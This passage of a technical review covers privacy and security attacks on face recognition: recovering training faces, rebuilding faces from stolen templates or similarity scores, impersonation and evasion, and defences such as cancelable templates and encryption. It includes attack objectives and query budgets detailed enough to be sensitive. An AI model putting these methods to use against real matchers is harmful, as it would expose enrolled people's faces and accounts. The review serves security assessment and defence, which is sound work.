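Gemini also makes mistakes. On real photographs it accepted 93.84% of same-person pairs and wrongly accepted 4.41% of different-person pairs, so the 1.56% for MetFaces is no more than its errors could produce. It does worse on reconstructions. Ho and colleagues had four people judge 300 of them and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 22.88% of the reconstructions that these people had rejected, so the 28% for PPA may be too high. In a second comparison with human judgement in the same paper, the false positive rate was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the usual evaluation model. An error rate of 43.70% is serious, but it is well below the rates of up to 99% that Ho and colleagues report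 when they treat Gemini's answers as the truth.

The usual scoring can also err in the other direction. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored the same saved pictures with two evaluation models, an ordinary one and one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to fool the network. Such training makes a network rely more on features that people can see. Switching from the ordinary evaluator to the adversarially trained one lowered the measured attack accuracy against an undefended FaceScrub classifier from 82.3% to 46.3%, but raised it from 43.0% to 90.1% against a classifier that had itself undergone adversarial training. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth. A published attack accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which network scored the pictures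 and whether anyone looked at them.

### Attackers who see only the answers

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues also tried a black-box version of their attack, which estimates the gradient by changing each of the 10,304 pixels slightly in both directions and observing the returned probability. Each step takes about 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds a query. They estimated that a full attack on either of the two networks with hidden layers would take 50 to 80 days, while the attack on the softmax model still succeeded in about a minute. When the returned probabilities were rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack produced no recognisable face, and when they were rounded to the nearest 0.1, it produced no picture at all. They concluded that operators could avoid such attacks with almost no downside, but they had not tested whether an attacker could adapt.

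Later attacks use a generator, which reduces the search from thousands of pixels to a few hundred numbers, and label-only attacks don't need probabilities. One label-only attack, BREP-MI, tries points around the current candidate and moves away from those that the model labels as someone else. Ho and colleagues tested it on a CelebA classifier that returned only a name, and Gemini matched 72.91% of the reconstructions to the right person (80.94% by the usual scoring). An operator who rounds or hides the probabilities therefore slows an attacker down but doesn't prevent the attack.

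That result is far better than PPA's 28% with full access to a FaceScrub model, but the two set-ups differ in training faces, network and resolution, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of access. The choice of public faces clearly matters. In the table's PLGMI rows, the attack loses about 25 points when the generator learns from Flickr portraits instead of other CelebA pictures. An attacker who can find public photographs similar to the private ones in pose, lighting and cropping has an advantage.

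### Defences and what they cost

A developer can also try to train a model that reveals less about its training faces. The table shows Smith and colleagues' measurements of six such attempts on FaceScrub, all with the same type of network. The third column gives accuracy on new photographs of the same people. The last two columns use the ordinary evaluation model, so their absolute levels are open to the objections of Ho and colleagues.

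| Defence | What the developer changes | Accuracy | Attack accuracy, standard PPA | Attack accuracy, best of three variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | Limits mutual information | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | Limits a related measure of dependence | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | Learns the early layers from public pictures only | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
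| NegLS | Uses negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | Plants decoy patterns for the attack to find | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| AT-AT | Rewards patterns that people cannot see | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

MID adds a training penalty that grows with mutual information, which here measures how much the network passes on about the input picture. Label smoothing changes the training targets. With $C$ people and a smoothing constant $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ instead of 1 for the correct person, and $\alpha/C$ instead of 0 for everyone else. NegLS makes $\alpha$ negative, which pushes the network to reject the wrong people more strongly than usual and weakens the gradients that the attack follows.

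The last column shows how much of this protection was lost when the attack changed. Smith and colleagues made the search steps ten times larger and tried two other identity losses. One was the ordinary $-\log P_T(y\mid x)$. The size of its gradient with respect to the raw output for person $y$ is $1-P_T(y\mid x)$, which shrinks to 0.01 once the classifier is 99% sure, so the search stalls before the face is finished. The other used the NegLS defence's negative smoothing in the attack, with $\alpha=-0.05$. The gradient size then becomes roughly $1.05-P_T(y\mid x)$, which is 0.06 at 99% and never falls below about 0.05. Attack accuracy against NegLS rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. False positives alone probably do not explain the rise, because the distance between reconstructions and real photographs, measured by a separate face-recognition network, fell from 1.217 to 0.796. For the undefended model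 under the standard attack, it was 0.806.

The measured effect of the defences also changes when Gemini scores the pictures. On another FaceScrub network, Ho and colleagues found that TL-DMI cut the usual attack accuracy from 84.69% to 34.17%, but the share of pictures that Gemini accepted fell only from 28.68% to 25.09%. TL-DMI also lowered recognition accuracy by 2.35 points. Negative smoothing did better, with 10.54% of pictures accepted and a loss of 2.65 points in recognition accuracy. Those tests used the standard attack, so the figure for negative smoothing may well be too favourable.

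Defences can reduce recognition accuracy much more on harder data such as CelebA, which has fewer photographs per person. Without a defence, the network recognised 84.5% of new pictures and the standard attack succeeded in 45.9% of cases. RoLSS, a defence that removes some of the shortcut connections between layers, cut attack accuracy to 4.6%, but recognition accuracy fell to 53.7%, which would be too low to be useful in practice. MID lowered recognition accuracy to 80.2% without reducing attack accuracy (47.4%).

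#### Does hiding the photographs help?

MID and BiDO assume that a model leaks faces because it has absorbed too much information about its training pictures. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested this idea in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. They found that BiDO had not lowered the statistic it is meant to lower, which measures dependence between pictures and the model's internal signals. When they retuned BiDO so that the statistic fell sharply in most layers, attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%. They also trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled names, so that it could only memorise them. It memorised 99.6% of them, and the attack recovered nothing useful. A successful attack therefore recovers what a person's photographs have in common, producing a likeness that need not match any one training picture.

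A third experiment bears on proposals to split or encrypt training photographs so that nobody handles a whole face. Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The network still recognised 91.0% of new pictures, and the attack still succeeded in 59.2% of cases. The attack succeeded in 63.4% of cases against an undefended network that they stopped training early, at a similar recognition accuracy of 91.7%. The experiment did not test splitting or encryption, and both can protect the photographs from someone who steals the files. But if the finished model has learned to tell people apart, an attacker can start from the model, and it seems to matter little how much of each photograph was used in training.

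Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. A training procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Developers achieve this by adding noise during training, which usually lowers accuracy. If a record is one photograph, the guarantee for a person with $k$ photographs weakens to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. FaceScrub models learn from about 64 photographs per person, so even a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows a factor of about 600. A developer can define a record as everything from one person, but that takes more noise. Fredrikson and colleagues called it an open question whether differential privacy would help against inversion. Neither Torp and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues include it among the defences they compare, so their results don't show how much it would reduce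 accuracy.

#### Paying with resistance to evasion

AT-AT, from Torp and colleagues, is the only defence in the table that the stronger attacks did not weaken. They add a tiny change to a photograph of one person so that the network identifies it as someone else, then train the network to give that wrong identity. The network learns to depend on patterns invisible to people, so an attacker who follows its gradients does not arrive at a recognisable face. In a randomised trial with ten networks, this training reduced attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%.

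However, a network trained this way is easier to fool with the tiny changes of an evasion attack, which makes it a poor choice for a matcher that guards a door. Torp and colleagues argue that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI have a milder, unintended version of the same trade-off. Across 18 models, they could predict inversion attack accuracy almost perfectly from how well each model withstood small alterations ($R^2$ about 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

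A close fit is not very surprising with 18 models and four predictors. Smith and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, found that the published formula did far worse on defences and training methods outside the original set, with an $R^2$ of 0.317. The $R^2$ reached 0.740 when they refitted the formula using the stronger attacks and the second evaluation model. The link looks real but loose, and nobody has shown that every defence against inversion must weaken a model against evasion. If a vendor advertises protection against inversion, an assessor can still reasonably ask for evasion tests on the same model.

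### Matchers without an output layer

The attacked networks in all these studies still had one output per training person. Developers of face matchers normally remove that output layer after training, keep the feature extractor and let customers enrol people who were not in the training data. An attacker who steals such an extractor has no $P_T(y\mid x)$ to maximise. A matcher's similarity scores compare a face with enrolled people, not training people. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds enrolled faces from such scores. It distinguishes this from recovering training faces, although it calls its attack model inversion.

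The removed layer deserves some attention, because it resembles a template database. Many face extractors learn through a final layer that, apart from a margin added during training, has the form

$$P_T(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\kappa\cos\theta_y}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\cos\theta_j}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the template of picture $x$ and a list of numbers $W_j$ that the layer stores for training person $j$, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Training pulls the templates of each person's photographs towards $W_j$, so $W_j$ becomes a kind of average template for that person. Someone who obtains the extractor together with this layer has a template for every person in the training set and can attack them one by one. Without the layer, the files contain nothing that corresponds to a particular person. None of these experiments tests whether training faces could be recovered from the extractor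 alone by some other route.

Some systems resemble the laboratory set-up. Fredrikson and colleagues pointed to commercial services, such as Kairos and SkyBiometry, that let customers train a model on labelled photographs and then query it for names. An office that trains a small classifier on its own staff is in a similar position to the 2015 experiment with 40 people, and its training faces and enrolled faces belong to the same employees. With a matcher bought from a vendor, the people at risk are mostly strangers whose photographs were used for training. The benchmark models learned 530 or 1,000 celebrities from a few dozen pictures each, and the results do not show how leakage changes at the scale of a commercial extractor.

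The attacker's gain also depends on the labels. A reconstruction of "person 48,213" shows an unknown person unless the attacker also has the list that links numbers to names. If that person's pictures are already online, a search engine is an easier way to get the face. The serious cases involve people whose pictures are hard to find publicly, such as the staff of a sensitive site or patients in a medical study. A buyer can narrow the risk considerably by asking the vendor whose photographs trained the model and whether any copy of the output layer or the list of names still exists.

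## Laboratory studies: rebuilding a face from a stored template

A thief who copies a matcher's database has more information than one who holds only a trained model. Each row contains a template $t=F(x)$, which the extractor $F$ computed from an enrolled person's photograph $x$. In template inversion, the thief looks for a picture $\hat x$ whose template $F(\hat x)$ is close to $t$. This picture may open the person's account, and if it also resembles $x$, the thief learns what the person looks like. The attack doesn't require the extractor to have an output layer, so it applies to the kind of matcher that the experiments on training faces left out.

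Almost all the experiments also let the thief run any photograph through the same extractor and read the resulting template. A thief can often get this access by buying the same product. The thief can then check each attempt and collect any number of photographs with their templates.

### Searching for a face that fits

One family of attacks searches the output of a face generator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffUMI*, describe an attack that also goes by the name DiffMI. Their generator $G$ is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a portrait by removing the noise step by step. It learned from photographs of other people and needs no further training for a new victim or matcher. The attacker keeps $G$ fixed and adjusts the noise $z$:

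$$\max_{\delta}\ s\big(F(G(z+\delta)),\,t\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\delta$ is the change to the noise. The attacker first prepares 1,000 noise samples of 196,608 numbers each. A statistical test and a face detector weed out samples that would not give a proper portrait. This happens only once, and the same stock serves for every victim. The attacker then compares the templates of the 1,000 portraits with the stolen one and keeps the three closest. Starting with the best, the attack follows the gradient for up to 100 small steps, and moves on to the next candidate if the similarity stays too low.

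Two limits keep the search from producing a picture that scores well but does not show a person. The first, $\epsilon$, is 35 for ArcFace, a widely used face matcher, or about 8% of the typical length of a noise sample. The second stops the attack at a similarity of 0.99, about the highest that ArcFace gives to two real photographs. When Wang and colleagues let the search run longer against another matcher, the extra steps barely raised the score on that matcher and lowered the score on a second one.

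When the attacker had full access to ArcFace, the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph in 98.55% of cases and other photographs of the same person in 94.72%. A lenient threshold inflates these figures. Wang and colleagues set it where the false match rate (FMR) equals the false non-match rate, which for ArcFace was a similarity of 0.23. The recent matchers that Terhörst and colleagues tested needed a similarity of about 0.30 for an FMR of one in a thousand.

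An attacker without gradients can try changes one at a time and check how each affects the similarity. If $V$ is the size of the stock, $N$ the number of candidates kept and $t_{\max}$ the limit on steps, the search takes at most $V+N\,t_{\max}$ queries. It needs many more steps than a search with gradients. Earlier attacks of this type were so slow that one group tested theirs on only 20 faces.

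### Training a network to do it in one pass

The alternative is to train a network $R$ once, so that $\hat x=R(t)$ comes out immediately. The attacker puts a public collection such as FFHQ through the extractor and trains $R$ to turn the templates back into the photographs. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, use four loss terms, which up to scaling are:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac1d\|F(\hat x)-t\|^2}_{\text{template}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac1n\|\hat x-x\|^2}_{\text{pixel}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{l}\|\phi_l(\hat x)-\phi_l(x)\|^2}_{\text{perceptual}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac1{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}|A_i(\hat x)-A_i(x)|}_{\text{attribute}}$$

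Here $d$ is the number of values in the template and $n$ the number in the picture. The template term rewards pictures that the matcher accepts. The pixel term compares colours pixel by pixel and, used alone, tends to produce blurry averages. The perceptual term compares the internal signals $\phi_l$ of a network trained to recognise objects, so it responds to texture and shape. The attribute term uses a classifier $A$ that estimates 40 traits of a face.

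The template term is hard for a black-box attacker to reduce, because doing so requires the gradient of the target matcher. Much of the work on these attacks has gone into finding ways around this.

In 2018, Mai and colleagues left the term out. Their network, NbNet, was trained with pixel or perceptual loss and enlarged a template step by step into a small, blurry picture. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, later tested three versions of NbNet against ArcFace on MOBIO, a set of mobile-device pictures of 150 people. At an FMR of 0.1%, the rebuilt faces were accepted in 2.9%, 21.0% and 23.8% of cases.

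From 2021, researchers replaced the part that draws the face with StyleGAN, a ready-made generator of high-resolution portraits. The attacker only has to train a small network that maps a template to StyleGAN's input code. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) trained this mapping against a second network trained to distinguish the mapped codes from genuine StyleGAN codes, which keeps the portraits realistic. In related work they used a generator that produces three-dimensional faces, so the attacker can pick the camera angle most likely to be accepted. In 2024 they showed that the mapping can be trained on synthetic faces alone.

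Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-FTI*, keep the template term but compute it on a substitute matcher. They also train a small network to predict from the template which verbal descriptions of eyes, nose and mouth fit the face. The descriptions come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Without this part, the share of rebuilt faces that matched another photograph of the person fell from 81.7% to 46.6%. During an attack, the network predicts the descriptions from the template alone, so they can improve the rebuilt face but cannot add facts about the victim, although Dai and colleagues describe them as information beyond the template.

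LBFTI goes back to a purpose-built network and small images of 128 by 128 pixels. Separate generators draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and a final generator, which receives the template again, combines them and adds hair and background. When Shen and colleagues removed the template from this last step, success on other photographs fell from 95.1% to 14.4%, so drawing the parts separately does not by itself explain the result.

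### Translating one matcher's templates into another's

An attacker can also avoid training any generator. Arc2Face is a public model that draws a portrait from the template of one particular matcher. Its developers trained it on 42 million face images. The stolen template usually comes from a different matcher, so it means nothing to Arc2Face. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues put 60,000 public photographs through both matchers and learned a translation $M$ by minimising

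$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|M\,F_{\text{victim}}(x_i)-F_{\text{Arc2Face}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

$M$ is a single linear layer. For templates of 512 numbers it has about 262,000 weights, which is very small by current standards, and training it requires no gradients from the victim's matcher. The reported success rates were higher than those of earlier attacks on every matcher and dataset compared. The more accurate matchers were also easier to attack, which makes sense because a template that separates people well has to hold a lot of information about each face.

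*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) describes Face Embedding Mapping (FEM), an attack that follows the same plan but uses a different public generator and a three-layer network instead of the linear one. One pass over the training photographs took three hours, compared with 51 hours for the 2023 StyleGAN attack. Rebuilding a face took 2.6 seconds, compared with 111 seconds for the search-based attack MAP2V.

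Han and colleagues also attacked four matchers that the research literature describes as privacy-preserving. These matchers alter the photograph so that nobody can view it before it reaches the extractor, but they store an ordinary template. On two of them, the MAP2V attack succeeded only 28.0% and 20.2% of the time, averaged over the four matchers used to judge the reconstructed faces at an FMR of 1%. The FEM attack succeeded 83.1% and 67.6% of the time. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a template is safe.

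### How often the rebuilt face passes

The table gives results measured at a fixed FMR. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the success rate against the photograph used to make the stolen template, and the second is the rate against a different photograph of the same person. The second better indicates whether the attack has recovered the person's face. LFW is Labeled Faces in the Wild, and CelebA-HQ contains celebrity portraits. The last two rows come from *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to build one inverter for every kind of template.

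| Attack and source of the figures | Stolen template | Attacker's knowledge | Test faces | FMR | Same matcher | Another matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack of 2023, Shen and colleagues | ArcFace | White-box in effect | LFW | 0.1% | 99.8% / 69.8% | ElasticFace: 84.9% / 35.4% |
| DSCasConv (2024), Shen and colleagues | ArcFace | White-box | LFW | 0.1% | 99.98% / 98.4% | – |
| CLIP-FTI, Dai and colleagues | ArcFace | Black-box, with a substitute | LFW | 0.1% | 99.4% / 81.7% | HRNet 65.2%, AttentionNet 43.6%, GhostNet 27.6% (original photograph) |
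| FEM, Han and colleagues | IRSE50 | Black-box | CelebA-HQ | 1% | – | 65.7% to 99.2% on four matchers |
| LBFTI, Shen and colleagues | ArcFace | White-box in effect | LFW | 0.1% | 99.9% / 95.1% | ElasticFace: 99.4% / 94.1% |
| GMoE-FTI, Shen and colleagues | ArcFace (used in training) | White-box in effect | LFW | 0.1% | 99.2% / 57.2% | – |
| GMoE-FTI, Shen and colleagues | AdaFace (not used in training) | No access to the extractor | LFW | 0.1% | 36.6% / 16.8% | – |

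Calling these attacks "white-box in effect" is a judgement about their set-up, since the LBFTI and GMoE-FTI papers both describe a black-box attacker. But both methods use the matcher that leaked the template to compute the template term in their training loss, and reducing that term normally requires the matcher's gradients. A real black-box attacker would need a substitute matcher and should expect weaker results.

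On ArcFace, DSCasConv, a purpose-built network from 2024, gets past the matcher more often than any later attack, although its pictures are slightly blurred. The 25.3% improvement claimed in the LBFTI paper depends on comparing its method only with StyleGAN-based attacks. Much of the later progress is in how the pictures look, which matters when a member of staff also looks at them. In the LBFTI survey, 85% of participants found LBFTI's faces more similar to the originals than those of rival attacks.

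Success on a second matcher varies much more. ArcFace and ElasticFace share a network design, and all the matchers in Dai and colleagues' experiments were trained on the same collection of photographs, so a face may pass both partly because they make the same mistakes. HRNet, AttentionNet and GhostNet use different designs and accept far fewer of the faces. Some of that gap arises because HRNet and AttentionNet also reject many real same-person pairs. When Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested them on LFW at the same FMR, they recognised only 78% and 73% of such pairs. This does not explain the gap on AgeDB, where the photographs of a person span many years. The two matchers recognised over 96% of real pairs on that dataset but accepted only 9.8% and 2.0% of the CLIP-FTI faces.

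LBFTI also does much worse on AgeDB, where only 33.0% of its rebuilt faces matched another photograph of the person on ArcFace at an FMR of 0.1%. A face rebuilt from a ten-year-old passport template may therefore fail against a recent photograph, though it may still pass against the template it came from.

#### Templates from an unknown matcher

The attacks above require access to the extractor that made the template. Shen and colleagues sort extractors into five groups by how their training arranges templates in space, and train one mapping network for each group. A classifier estimates which group a stolen template belongs to and weights the five outputs accordingly. Another network merges the weighted outputs into a code for StyleGAN. On six extractors not used in training, between 25% and 37% of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph at an FMR of 0.1%. The match rate for the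 rival attacks stayed near 0.1%, the rate expected by chance.

This result is surprising and needs independent replication. Nothing in ordinary training fixes which position in a template carries which information. If a developer shuffled the 512 numbers in every template the same way, the matcher would work as before, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on their order. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues point out that even two ArcFace models produce incompatible templates if they start from different weights and learn from different photographs. An inverter that has never seen an extractor should therefore have no way to know its order. Shen and colleagues also found that each of the five mapping networks failed on unfamiliar templates when tested alone. The attack may work because some public extractors share starting weights or other parts of their training, in which case it would not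 carry over to a vendor's own model. A vendor should not rely on this, because an attacker who buys the product no longer faces an unknown extractor.

### Less than a whole template

Some organisations split each template across two servers so that one break-in does not reveal all of it. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing part of each template with zeros and feeding the result to a mapping network trained on complete templates. With less than 30% of the numbers left, 32.5% of the rebuilt faces still passed ArcFace at an FMR of 1%, compared with 76.1% for complete templates. The pictures had visible flaws but could still show sex, ethnicity and the general shape of the face. The experiment may understate the danger, because an attacker who expects to steal half a template could train the network on halves.

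#### Scores alone

Razzhigaev and colleagues do without the template altogether. Their attacker knows a user's identifier, submits pictures and reads the similarity scores. The search runs among combinations of 1,024 "eigenfaces", the patterns that account for most of the variation in a public collection of portraits. A face is then the average face $\mu$ plus a weighted sum $Ec$ of these patterns, and the attacker looks for the weights $c$. In each step the attacker picks a random direction $u$, obtains the scores $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the faces at $c+u$ and $c-u$, and updates

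$$c\ \leftarrow\ c+\eta\,k\,\frac{s_+-s_-}{2\sigma}\,u,$$

where $k=1{,}024$, $\sigma$ sets the size of $u$ and $\eta$ is the step length. If the score rises in one direction, the weights move that way. Ten short runs from different starts choose the best beginning for a long one. That makes about 20,000 steps and 40,000 queries per face. (The paper also gives 20,000 queries, but each step takes two.) After 20,000 to 25,000 steps, the score on the attacked matcher kept rising while the score on a second matcher levelled off.

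The reported success rates are hard to compare with those in the table. Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with a rebuilt face and measured how well a matcher separated these pairs from pairs of strangers. On LFW, ArcFace, the attacked matcher, classified 99.78% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.83% when all the photographs were real. FaceNet, which was not attacked, classified 92.23% correctly, compared with 99.18%. The test used the threshold that worked best on pairs that already included rebuilt faces. A working system sets its threshold beforehand, so it could reject some rebuilt faces that this test accepted.

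An account that locks after five failed logins is in little danger from 40,000 queries. A service that finds look-alikes or compares uploaded photographs may allow them. An attacker who also has access to the extractor needs far fewer. If templates have length 1, the score of a probe face with template $q_j$ is $s_j=q_j\cdot t$, a linear equation in the unknown numbers of $t$. With 512 suitable probes, the attacker has 512 equations and can solve for the template:

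$$t=Q^{-1}s,$$

where the rows of $Q$ are the probe templates. The attacker can then run any of the inversion attacks on the result. Rounding the scores disturbs the solution, particularly if the probe faces resemble each other, but extra probes help to average out the error. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, include a score-based attack called Bob that also works algebraically, and it succeeded on face matchers.

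### From the file to the camera

All the success rates in the table come from image files that the researchers fed straight to a matcher, as in an injection attack. A print, screen or mask held up to a camera has marks that the file lacks, such as paper edges or screen glare. Han and colleagues ran their files through FASNet, a network trained to detect fakes. It easily rejected blurry faces made by an older method but was less able to reject the more realistic ones. Because this test also used files, it is weak evidence of how the faces would do against a camera that checks for fakes.

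They also show a few rebuilt faces that Face++, a commercial comparison service, scored as matches. These examples show that the attack can work against a commercial product, but not how often it does.

#### Fingerprints and irises

Recent inversion research concentrates on faces, but the same reasoning applies to other traits. A common fingerprint template lists the positions and directions of the points where ridges end or fork, so it is already a rough drawing of the finger. Bontrager and colleagues used their fingerprint generator to find prints that match many people, but it could also search for a print that fits one stolen template. Iris templates are often strings of bits, so Durbet and colleagues' bit-flipping method applies to them. This research does not provide a current success rate for fingerprint or iris products, and the face figures should not be used as a substitute.

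### Protecting the stored template

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, sets three requirements for a protected template. It should be irreversible, so that nobody can recover the biometric data from it; unlinkable, so that nobody can tell whether records in two databases come from the same person; and renewable, so that the organisation can cancel it and issue a different one for the same face.

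An ordinary template meets none of them. The inversion attacks show that it is reversible. The translation $M$ suggests that templates are also easy to link, because a thief with databases from two vendors could translate one set of templates and compare it with the other. Changing the extractor after a theft does not cancel the old template either, because a face rebuilt from it may still resemble the victim closely enough to pass the new matcher.

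#### Templates that can be cancelled

A cancelable template adds a secret that the organisation can change. In the simplest version, the system multiplies every template by a secret rotation matrix $K$. Rotation leaves the angle between two templates unchanged:

$$(Kx)\cdot(Ky)=x\cdot y.$$

The matcher works as well on the rotated templates as it did before, and after a theft the organisation re-enrols everyone with a new $K$. Anyone who gets hold of $K$ can rotate the template back. If all users share one $K$, the thief may not need it. The extractor and rotation then act as a single extractor, and a thief who can run photographs through it can train an inversion network on the output.

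Han and colleagues attacked three more elaborate schemes. PolyProtect feeds the numbers of a template into polynomials whose parameters differ from user to user. SlerpFace rotates the template towards random noise. MLP-Hash passes the template through a small network with random weights and reduces the output to zeros and ones. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that each of four matchers accepted at an FMR of 1%. The first row is a control, in which they put an unprotected template into the generator without translating it.

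| Stolen template | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, not translated | 7.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| Unprotected, translated | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| MLP-Hash, one secret for everyone | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |

For PolyProtect and SlerpFace, the figures on three of the four matchers are only slightly above the control, so the two schemes resisted the attack fairly well, although Han and colleagues present the results as evidence that it works on protected templates. The exception, MobileFace, is a doubtful test because it also accepted 66.8% of the faces that the 2023 StyleGAN attack had built from MLP-Hash templates, while the other three accepted less than 1%.

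MLP-Hash did badly, but Han and colleagues gave every user the same random weights, whereas its designers meant each user to have their own. The experiment therefore shows what happens if an operator skips the individual secrets, which is a plausible shortcut, and does not test the full scheme. It also did not cover a thief who steals the user's PolyProtect parameters along with the template. An operator who stores both on one server should assume that this will happen.

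#### Comparing templates under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers, so templates stay unreadable even during comparison, which ordinary encryption doesn't allow. For templates of length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$, which needs only these two operations. The server computes an encrypted score, and the key holder decrypts only that score. A thief who copies the database without the key has no readable templates to invert.

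Encryption takes a lot of computing time, as Han and colleagues object. Its protection also depends on who controls the key, because one corrupt or careless administrator with control of both the key and the database can undo it. A service that returns decrypted scores is still open to Razzhigaev and colleagues' attack, and one that returns only yes or no is still open to guessing.

#### Removing identity from the numbers

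George and colleagues, who work for the identity-checking company Persona, studied systems that handle pictures of people without needing to recognise anyone, for instance to find copies of the same document photograph. Such systems use general image encoders like CLIP, which also turn a picture into a list of numbers. To remove identity, George and colleagues average the numbers for each person in a labelled collection, find the $r$ directions in which these averages differ most, and delete them:

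$$\tilde z=\frac{Pz}{\|Pz\|},\qquad P=I-U_rU_r^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U_r$ are those directions, with $r$ set to 192 or 256. A simple classifier using CLIP's embeddings to recognise people succeeded in 16.4% of same-person comparisons on CelebA before the deletion and 11.9% after it. With more pictures per person, the figures were 19.8% and 13.0%. The results after deletion are well above the "near chance" performance that George and colleagues claim, though other encoders came closer to it. The target FMR was one in 10,000, but the CelebA test had only about 6,400 comparisons between strangers, too few to measure a rate that low.

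The general encoders resisted template inversion even when their identity directions were left in place. At a very loose threshold of about 0.11, four attacks rebuilt matching faces from face matchers' templates in 67% to 100% of cases, but almost never from the general encoders' templates. Deleting the identity directions made no material difference. Deletion is unsuitable for a matcher that controls entry, because it removes the directions that tell people apart. An organisation that only wants to find duplicate images can avoid storing face templates by choosing an encoder that was not trained to recognise faces.

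## Laboratory studies: inputs that make a matcher decide wrongly

A face rebuilt from a template passes because it resembles the victim. In an evasion attack, the attacker usually starts from a picture of their own face and changes it until the matcher makes a mistake, while a person looking at the picture still sees the attacker. Let $x$ be the attacker's picture, $t_v$ the victim's template and $t_a$ the attacker's own. The two aims are then two searches for a change $\delta$:

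$$\text{impersonation:}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ s\big(F(x+\delta),t_v\big)\qquad\qquad \text{dodging:}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ s\big(F(x+\delta),t_a\big)$$

The extractor $F$ turns an input into a template, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two templates. Impersonation succeeds if the altered input's similarity to the target's template rises above the threshold, and dodging succeeds if its similarity to the attacker's own enrolled template falls to the threshold or below. Neither attack needs a stolen template, because an ordinary photograph of the person yields one that is close enough.

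$\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the whole picture with a photograph of the victim. In many digital attacks, no pixel value may move by more than a few brightness steps. In wearable attacks, the attacker may make any change inside a small area and none outside it. By the gradient argument, if all parts of the face matter equally, an attacker who alters only a twentieth of the face must change each pixel there about 20 times as much to move the score as far, so two brightness steps become 40. A camera can record a change of that size, but a guard can also see it.

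Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) limit the change differently in *StyleAT*. Their attack, BoundStyle, makes a bounded edit to the numbers a generator uses to produce the attacker's portrait. The face may look slightly older, turned or differently lit, but people should still recognise it.

### What the threshold does to the results

Researchers choose the threshold for their experiments. A loose threshold makes impersonation easier, because the attacker needs a lower score to match, and dodging harder, because the attacker must push the score down further. Several recent studies use a false match rate (FMR) of 1% or 5%, although Frontex recommends 0.1% or lower. Their results therefore overstate how often impersonation would succeed against a strict system and may understate how often dodging would.

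*Adv-TGD* (2026), a study of impersonation, reports as a control how often its four matchers accepted the attackers' unaltered pictures as the victim. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 13.6% and averaged 4.3%. An attack that reached 20% on the most lenient matcher would have gained only about six points over unaltered pictures.

A high score against the victim may not be enough either. If the attacker is also enrolled, an identification search may still return the attacker's own record first. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, therefore combine a "pull" towards the victim with a "push" away from the attacker. Write $s_v$ for the score against the victim and $s_a$ for the score against the attacker. The quantity to minimise is in effect

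$$\lambda_1(1-s_v)+\lambda_2\max(0,\ s_a-s_v+\tau),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The second term disappears once the victim's score leads by the margin $\tau$.

The attack succeeded in 27% of cases against FaceNet, an older face matcher, on celebrity photographs. Claudel and colleagues had full access to the matcher and worked only with image files. They give neither the value of the threshold nor its FMR, so the average scores are more informative than the success rate. The altered pictures' similarity to the victim rose from 0.18 to 0.48, but their similarity to the attacker fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. A search of a database containing both people would probably still have identified the attacker. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases on a second model, but that model was a poor matcher to begin with, giving two random strangers an average similarity of 0.68.

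### Why a change that works in a file can fail on a camera

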